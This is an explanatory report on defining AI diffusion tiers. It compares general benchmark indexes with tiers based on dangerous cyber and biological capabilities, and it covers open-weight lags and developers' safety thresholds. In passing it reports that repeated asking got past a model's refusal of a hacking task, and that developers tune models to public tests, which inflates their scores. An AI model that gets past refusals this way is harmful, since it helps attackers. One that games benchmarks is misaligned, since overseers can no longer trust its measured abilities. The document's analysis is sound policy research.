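# Defining AI diffusion tiers by dangerous capabilities or by general benchmarks

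## What is a diffusion tier, and what must be decided to define one?

Diffusion is the spread of an artificial intelligence (AI) capability from its first developers to other companies, states, groups and individuals. A diffusion tier is one level of a variable that records who can use a given capability at a given time, such as only the company that built it or anyone with a good computer. The idea belongs to scenario planning, in which planners who cannot forecast the future describe several possible futures and test their policies against each one. They choose a few important but uncertain variables, give each a few levels, and combine the levels into different scenarios.

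### A published example

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) quickly wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists five "critical uncertainties": capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. The team described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. For ownership, access and constraints, the controlled extreme is that big technology companies own most systems and customers reach them over the internet. The open extreme is that start-ups and open-source projects matter more and people run models on their own machines.

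Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds. The team tested every outcome against every other, threw out the incoherent combinations and had 13 left, from which experts voted for five. GO-Science then scored the five from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty. These are the scores for capability and access:

| Scenario | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 |
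| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 |

Knife's Edge and AI Disappoints both score 1 on access, but the tightly held system in Knife's Edge may be so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses, while the one in AI Disappoints is only somewhat better than the chatbots of the early 2020s. The access score therefore means little without the capability score. Because the capability score is itself a single number for general ability, a planner who worries about hacking or pathogens cannot look up who has the means for either.

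The update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), renamed the variable "Distribution and model access" and described both ends of its five-point scale. At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise the best systems, freely downloadable models perform far worse, and prices are high. At 5, many developers compete, downloadable models are about as good as the rest, and everyone can afford the best. The scale combines at least three quantities that need not move together. GO-Science expects the leading edge to stay highly concentrated up to 2030 while many capabilities behind it become cheap commodities, which would combine features of both ends of the scale.

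Another way to build scenarios is to start from the threat. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) covers four classes of threat (power concentration, loss of control, AI-enabled biological attack and AI-enabled cyberattack) and combines the answers to three yes/no questions to produce eight scenarios for each class. The team then assessed what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario. The number of indispensable responses varied about as much within a class as between classes, which suggests that the type of hazard may matter less to a planner than its circumstances. The evidence is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, but it is a reason not to assume at the outset that a tier for every hazard is the better design.

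### The basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are determined by expensive training. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Such a model is often not open source in the traditional sense, because its developer withholds the training data and code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Users can access a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host.

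The difference matters for diffusion because it affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but users can often train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. Sometimes users don't need to retrain the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that asking again a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

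A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a general index combines many benchmarks into one score. The frontier is the best performance of any model at a given date, and anyone using the term must specify whether unreleased models count. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release model that beat every other model it had tried on a virology benchmark, so for a while the public could not use the model with the best known score. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. A dangerous capability is an ability that could directly enable severe harm, such as attacking computer networks without human help or helping to make a biological weapon.

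### Three tiers, one date

A very simple set of diffusion tiers could depend only on who has access: a few companies in Tier 1, about a dozen organisations in Tier 2, and anyone, through a public download, in Tier 3. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". The three tiers specify the level of diffusion but not the capability.

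The first example is essay writing, which was at Tier 3 at the end of July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had just tested GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes no essay test, but its science and mathematics exams are a reasonable substitute. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while three leading closed American models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. Results on mathematics competitions were similar. Scores this close to the maximum can hide real differences, but those differences hardly matter for a student who wants an essay.

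Network attack is harder to place. In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones in a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, reached 57%. A stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out in mid-July, and the company had announced that it would release the weights by 27 July. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested it on a cyber range, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines where a full break-in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the break-in in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

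Which tier has the ability to attack a network depends on how often a model must succeed. If it must finish the range at least once in ten tries, Tier 3 has had the ability since the day the weights were released. If it must finish most of the time, only Tier 1 has it. A separate test of exploit writing also points to Tier 1 if the bar is its highest rung, running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 reached that rung on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. The range had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

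The coder may have to leave the virology cell blank. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting of laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 43.8%. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did. But that test scored compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how skilled the model is at virology. The coder could fill the cell from exam scores, but only by assuming that skill in virology spreads at the same pace as skill in exams.

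The virology case also shows that the tier wording is ambiguous. OpenAI sold access to o3, so one could say that only OpenAI "had" the ability, or that every customer did, as far as the safeguards allowed. Each tier definition must state whether customer access counts. The institutes that tested the American models on network attack switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, but ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on.

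### Why capabilities spread: the compute account

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain diffusion through the falling price of training. "Compute" is the computing power that training uses. A developer invests *i* dollars, and hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Putting the two together gives

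*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)) = *f*꜀(*i*),

where *f*꜀ is what the paper calls compute efficiency. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same *i* buys a higher *p* each year.

That improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance, which benefits the biggest spender as well as everyone else. Suppose that some "Capability X" appears once performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford it. Then the large investor reaches it, later a middling company, and later still an individual with a small budget. By that time the large investor has moved on to something new. Each of the three tiers marks one of the three moments when a developer reaches Capability X.

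The paper's figures give an estimate of the pace. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given result roughly every six and a half months. Actual prices are consistent with this estimate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving about every six months. At the estimated rate, a developer with $10 million could match a $100 million model in a little under two years, and one with $100,000 could do it in about five and a half. These times are illustrative because the rate comes from image classifiers, but the order in which developers arrive does not depend on the rate.

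Pilz and colleagues deliberately keep the model simple and list what it leaves out. Leading companies increase their spending and keep their best algorithms to themselves, so the gap can widen even as capabilities spread. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest. The gap can also close if extra performance stops being useful and the leaders hit a ceiling, as they nearly have on science exams. Some hazards may not need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar biological tools could be relevant to weapons development.

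Training cost is an incomplete guide to a capability's tier, mainly because people can use models they did not train. A company that publishes its weights moves a capability from Tier 1 to Tier 3 in an afternoon, whatever the model cost to build. Someone who steals the weights also moves it, perhaps without anyone else knowing. Training costs therefore set only the latest date by which a capability becomes widely available, and the actual date depends on release decisions.

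### The time to prepare

The organisations that spend the most usually develop a dangerous capability first, so for a time a few organisations have it and most attackers do not. Pilz and colleagues call this a critical period, UK AISI refers to preparation time, and the policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). During this time, defenders can learn from the first models which threats to expect. They can also use those models defensively, for instance to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them with weaker models.

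This only works if somebody notices the capability early. Developers do not always find out what their models can do before release, in which case the period starts late or not at all. Toner writes that delaying the open release of new capabilities or forecasting them sooner could lengthen it. She also acknowledges that it may still be too short, because fixing the systems of thousands of infrastructure operators is slow, and because a new technique could suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded. Pilz and colleagues add that a head start is worth less where attack is easier than defence. They give the example of biology, where a very good protein model may not find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

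How defenders should use the time, and how much they need, depends on the hazard. To defend against hacking, they can patch software and build better defensive tools. For engineered pathogens, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines. Six months is useful for patching software but is very little time to develop a vaccine.

The length of the period also seems to vary by capability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, gives an average lag of four months on its general index in May 2026 and six to seven months on its cyber index in October. For GLM-5.2, CAISI instead estimated a shorter lag on cyber (about four months) than overall (about six). UK AISI, which found a lag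 of four to seven months on cyber that summer, warned against inferring anything about other capabilities from its result.

Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Suppose that open-weight models stay exactly four months behind on a general index for three years. A tier defined by that distance would not change in that time, yet whatever the best models could do, including any help with break-ins or pathogens, would be available for download four months later. Defining the tier by a fixed score on the index avoids this problem, but someone must then show that the score is a good proxy for the hazard. Naming the hazard and setting a threshold for it, as developers' own safety frameworks do, removes the need for a proxy. However, few organisations run the necessary tests, and Mengesha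 and colleagues note that thresholds differ substantially between developers. Defining a tier therefore requires deciding whether it should follow a general index or named hazards.

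## How do general benchmarks measure diffusion?

A tier based on a general index needs scores that stay comparable for years, which no single benchmark can provide. Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, after which every good model scores close to 100%. Two models from different years have often never been tested on the same benchmark. A general index therefore estimates one ability score per model from whatever results exist. Researchers can then measure diffusion by comparing the dates when closed and open-weight models reached the same score.

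### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-documented general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

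score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything.

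On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 has an expected score of σ(0.2 × (130 − 140)) = σ(−2), or 12%. A model at 150 has an expected score of 88%. The formula can also estimate ability from a score, so a score of 73% implies an ability of about 145. The benchmark barely distinguishes between models whose abilities are far from 140. For example, models at 90 and 110 would both score close to 0%.

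Researchers can link different benchmarks by using models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI gives data for three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 87% on a mock version of a hard American high-school competition and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. These two models have no test in common in these examples, but several others were tested on both the word problems and the mock competition, including GPT-4o mini, which scored 91% and 7%. Comparing each model's two scores shows how much harder the competition is, which allows Llama 2 and GPT-5 to be placed on one scale, at about 117 and 150.

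A computer does this for every model and benchmark at once. Ho and colleagues start with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then use a standard routine to adjust them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Their data set has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

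The formula predicts the same scores if you add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The zero point and the size of a unit are therefore free choices, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

A score of 152 on Epoch AI's index has no meaning by itself, but the gap between two models' scores can be translated into a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of time horizon. By that rule, a model 8 points behind another can handle tasks about a third as long. Time horizons are easier to interpret because people understand their unit. *On the estimation and validity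 of AI time horizons* (2026) describes Epoch AI's index as giving up that kind of interpretability in order to combine many benchmarks.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change without any change to the model. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and about 147 in its May 2026 table, so it would have crossed a tier boundary set at 145. Defining the boundary by a named model, such as "at least as able as GPT-5", is safer than using a bare number.

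### CAISI's scale

CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together from incomplete results. Psychologists developed it for exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

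*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*).

CAISI uses Epoch AI's formula without the slope and applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. If one model leads another, its odds of success are therefore higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead, would have odds of about 3 to 1 and solve the task 76% of the time. GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, would have odds of about 14 to 1 and solve it 93% of the time.

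Epoch AI collects results from many places, including developers' own reports, and adds tests that it runs itself. CAISI gives every model the same supporting software and the same limit on how much text it can read and write, but covers fewer models (35 in May, on 16 benchmarks). Its "general" score gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so one fifth of the score measures a dangerous capability, cyber.

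### Working out a lag by hand

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's May table. Its lag is the time since the release of the first closed model with at least that score. That model is Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. GPT-5 (150.00) and GPT-5 Pro (150.21, released on 7 October 2025) score slightly below Kimi K2.6. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

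No closed model scored exactly 151.60, because scores jump from one release to the next. Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better than Kimi K2.6, so comparing the two slightly understates the lag. Comparing Kimi K2.6 with the slightly worse GPT-5 Pro gives 195 days, which slightly overstates it.

The uncertainty in the scores matters more. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a confidence interval of 148.44 to 159.28, and the lag depends heavily on where in that range the true score lies:

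| Kimi K2.6's score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| 151.6 (best estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 159.3 (high end) | None in the index by 20 April 2026 | 0 days |

So the same model could be more than eight months behind or not behind at all. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, 150.79 to 161.36, covers most of the same range.

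The table overstates the uncertainty, however, because both models' scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty, and an error in those estimates shifts both scores. Epoch AI accounts for this by resampling. It repeatedly draws a new data set at random from the real one, refits the index, and compares the two models within that refit. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

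That rule favors open-weight models. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, is only 2 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5.2 in one refit out of twenty, the lag drops from 153 days to 130 or fewer.

### The published lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. For its May 2026 update, it found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and counted back to the last record-holding model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be strictly higher than the record-holder's, which is close to the method worked by hand above.

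The gap in points can be measured without such a rule. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 of their original units a year, or about 13 points on the published scale. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so the stricter figure of six months is probably the better summary.

CAISI found longer lags. Its May evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In July, CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that the gap was closing, because CAISI changed its benchmarks in between. The July set left out the abstract-reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

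In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) made a more recent estimate using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Raschka measured how many days passed between the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score and the release of each open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

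The lag is 64 or 93 days depending on how it is defined. It is shortest on the day of a release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Raschka's release-day figures leave out this waiting time, while Epoch AI's daily average includes it. The lag also depends on what counts as the start of access. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. If paying customers count, the lag at first access was 52 days.

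### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows how estimates of the same model's lag disagree. The lags on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking, come from two pseudonymous analysts, yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The last column gives lags from CAISI's scale or Epoch AI's.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on CAISI's or Epoch AI's scale |
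|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | about 1.5 months (scaling01) | about 5.3 months (scaling01, preliminary ECI) |

Switching from the first set of figures to the second would move all three models across a tier boundary set at a lag of four months.

#### Choice of benchmarks

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, caused the most argument. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on the Intelligence Index with a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56). Those three closed models had all come out within the previous seven weeks, so Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up with closed models.

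scaling01 disagreed, mainly because of how the index is put together. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand, and work by AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. The index also takes no account of how hard each test is. scaling01 therefore regards it as a good measure of everyday usefulness but not of general ability.

Kimi K3 did less well on FrontierMath, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. From this and other early results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score is between those of two closed models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before Kimi K3. Fable 5's ECI was 160.

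The better weighting depends on the purpose. A planner who cares about automating office work may prefer the Intelligence Index, while one who cares about hard scientific problems may prefer the ECI.

Artificial Analysis also changes its tests over time. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* scores Kimi K3 at 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47 on version 4.3 of the index. Both had been above 50 in July, so both would have dropped out of a tier that began at 50. Raschka used the Progress Index because it keeps models from different years on a common scale.

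#### Tuning to public tests

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the measured gap too small. CAISI's May evaluation fits this explanation. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it was eight months behind.

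V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions (96% to 97%, against 92% to 95%) and was within a point of it on graduate-level science questions. But V4 Pro was far behind on the two tests that CAISI counts as held out from training. It scored 46% on abstract-reasoning puzzles, against 63% for Opus 4.6, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

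Tuning may not be the whole explanation. The competition scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide a real difference in ability, and PortBench requires long stretches of independent work, which may be a weakness of V4 Pro. Anyone who assigns tiers using developers' own figures will still tend to place open-weight models too close to the frontier.

#### Unreleased models

All the lags above start at a closed model's public release, but the developer has the model earlier and sometimes does not release it. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it acknowledges that this may make its estimate of the gap too small.

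For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01, who cites Anthropic's documentation, employees had been able to use a version since 24 February, 42 days earlier. If Tier 1 begins when the first developer has a capability, every lag in this section leaves out part of the capability's time in Tier 1, and outsiders usually cannot tell how much.

#### Looking backward or forward

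The published lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the level open-weight models have now reached. Someone preparing for open-weight models to match today's best models needs to know how long that will take, which requires a forecast. The two periods are equal only if open-weight models advance at the same pace as closed ones.

scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3. The backward-looking gap was about five months. For the forward-looking gap, the target was Mythos Preview, whose ECI scaling01 put at about 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot's own, steeper trend reaches it in December 2026, after about eight and a half months.

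Later results suggest that this forecast may have been too slow. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 by early November, about seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Fable 5's ECI is within a point of the estimate for Mythos Preview. But Raschka used a different index, on which Kimi K3's lag at release (95 days) was shorter than on the ECI, so the forecast could still be right on Epoch AI's scale.

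### What a general index misses

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They used one to see whether the simplest version would give useful results, and in most respects it does. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on average. It also predicts time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do.

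Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call these differences weak evidence that companies optimise for different things. Two models with the same index score would fall in the same diffusion tier, yet they can have quite different abilities, including dangerous ones.

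The problem is greatest for specialised models. Epoch AI warns that a model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low score. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get any score, so a tool like AlphaFold, which cannot be tested on language tasks, would not appear in the index however useful it was to a weapons developer.

Scores are also least reliable near the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most results fall in the range where large differences in ability produce small differences in score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. These benchmarks best separate the leading models, so this adds to the uncertainty about how far apart those models are.

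Finally, an index covers only what its component benchmarks test. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 found that none covered cyber, biology or chemistry. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. The mathematics and software engineering indexes use subsets of the benchmarks in Epoch's general index, but the cyber index includes many that the general index leaves out.

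## What would a tier based on a dangerous capability look like?

A general index gives each model one number, but a tier based on a dangerous capability needs a more detailed definition. The claim "this model can help make a biological weapon" is vague until someone specifies the weapon, the amount of help and the person who gets it. A usable definition has five parts, which the table fills in for two hypothetical tiers.

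| Part | Biological tier | Cyber tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone makes a known pathogen as a weapon | Someone disrupts a well-defended network |
| Threshold | The model helps far more than the tools of 2021 did | The model carries out the whole attack without guidance |
| Reliability and cost | Its advice is good enough to get through every stage within a year | It succeeds in half of its attempts, for under $10,000 each |
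| Actor | One person with a basic technical background | A small criminal group |
| Route of access | A public service that refuses such requests | A programme for vetted security firms |

The first four rows define the capability and stay fixed for the whole scenario. The levels of the tier are routes of access, from developer only to vetted users, open service and download. At each date, a coder looks for the most open route by which the stated actor can get the stated help.

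### The five parts

The tier has to cover a hazard narrower than "biology" or "cyber". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, separates helping a novice make a known biological threat from helping an expert develop a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed most of the company's warning scores for known threats and none for new ones, so a single "biology" tier would misstate its ability in one of the two areas. For cyber, OpenAI's worst cases are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

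The threshold specifies how much the model must contribute. Biological thresholds are usually based on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, so they need a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were the best model already available, it would rise with every release, and a series of models could each add little while their combined uplift grew large. Cyber thresholds more often describe what the model does by itself, which testers can check without a comparison group of people.

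Reliability matters differently for the two hazards. Making a weapon takes many steps, and one bad answer can ruin the rest. If a model gives correct advice on each of ten steps 90% of the time, and the user cannot spot the errors, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%.

A hacker whose attack fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *q* = 0.1, that is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. If each attempt costs *c*, the average cost per success is *c*/*q*, which here is ten times the cost of an attempt. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures, which is more realistic for software tested on the attacker's own computer than for a guarded network. Irregular, a security firm,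 tested Astra for OpenAI and found that it solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. As with Kimi K3 on the cyber range, Astra's tier depends on which of these two figures is used.

Capability thresholds often leave the actor vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. "Novice" covers only the first two. A student with two free weeks and a funded group with two years may know equally little virology, yet a model that is useless to the student may be enough for the group. OpenAI's biological threshold defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background. Its cyber thresholds don't specify an actor, so the coder must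 choose one. That choice matters because a model that only matches the skill of a state hacking unit's staff adds little to that unit but could help a small criminal group a great deal.

A single model can offer different capabilities to different users at the same time. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to release Astra widely with safeguards, give a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber functions, and then extend those functions through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. The cyber results it reports are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so a coder who treated them as results for the public version would place the capability in too open a tier.

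Safeguards on a public service also vary in strength. On a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A coder can't infer from either figure what share of attackers would succeed, because attackers can try again and OpenAI also uses filters and account bans. OpenAI relies on the same mix of refusals, blocks and bans for biology. It tested the most dangerous biological skills on a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, so those scores measure the capability available to the developer rather than to its customers.

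Models can also move between routes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered a paid service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Thresholds already in use

A frontier AI safety policy typically commits a developer to certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers that had published such policies by 2025. The table gives the levels set by three companies and by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. Google DeepMind's levels come from version 3.0 of its Frontier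 Safety Framework, published in 2025.

| Level | Meaning | Public facts for a coder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Dated announcements and some test scores |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | Dated announcements and some test scores |
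| OpenAI High, cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Dated announcements and some test scores |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Dated announcements and some test scores |
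| Anthropic lower | Helps with chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | System cards |
| Anthropic higher | Helps with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | System cards |
| Google DeepMind critical capability level, biology | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reports on each model |
| Google DeepMind critical capability level, cyber | Helps with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reports on each model |
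| Shanghai yellow line | Early warning that a concrete threat scenario has become possible | Test results for named models |
| Shanghai red line | An unacceptable outcome | Test results for named models |

OpenAI's capability levels are the easiest to assign dates to. It released its first model at the High level for cyber capabilities in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model two days later.

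A coder can copy these dates but would struggle to reach the same verdict independently. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the policy omits the details of the tests. Its wording is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the company concluded that Astra was Critical. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so someone with only its results might well have coded Astra as High.

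For biology, OpenAI adds numerical pass marks to its written definition. It uses four tests of laboratory skill, and on three of them the pass mark is a score that about a fifth of experts beat. Astra passed three of the four. One of those passes, on the test of tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing the work, depended on OpenAI counting refusals as correct answers. This raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the pass mark of 80%. An outsider who counted only correct answers would have found two passes. OpenAI calls its High rating a precaution and accepts that laboratory studies might overturn it.

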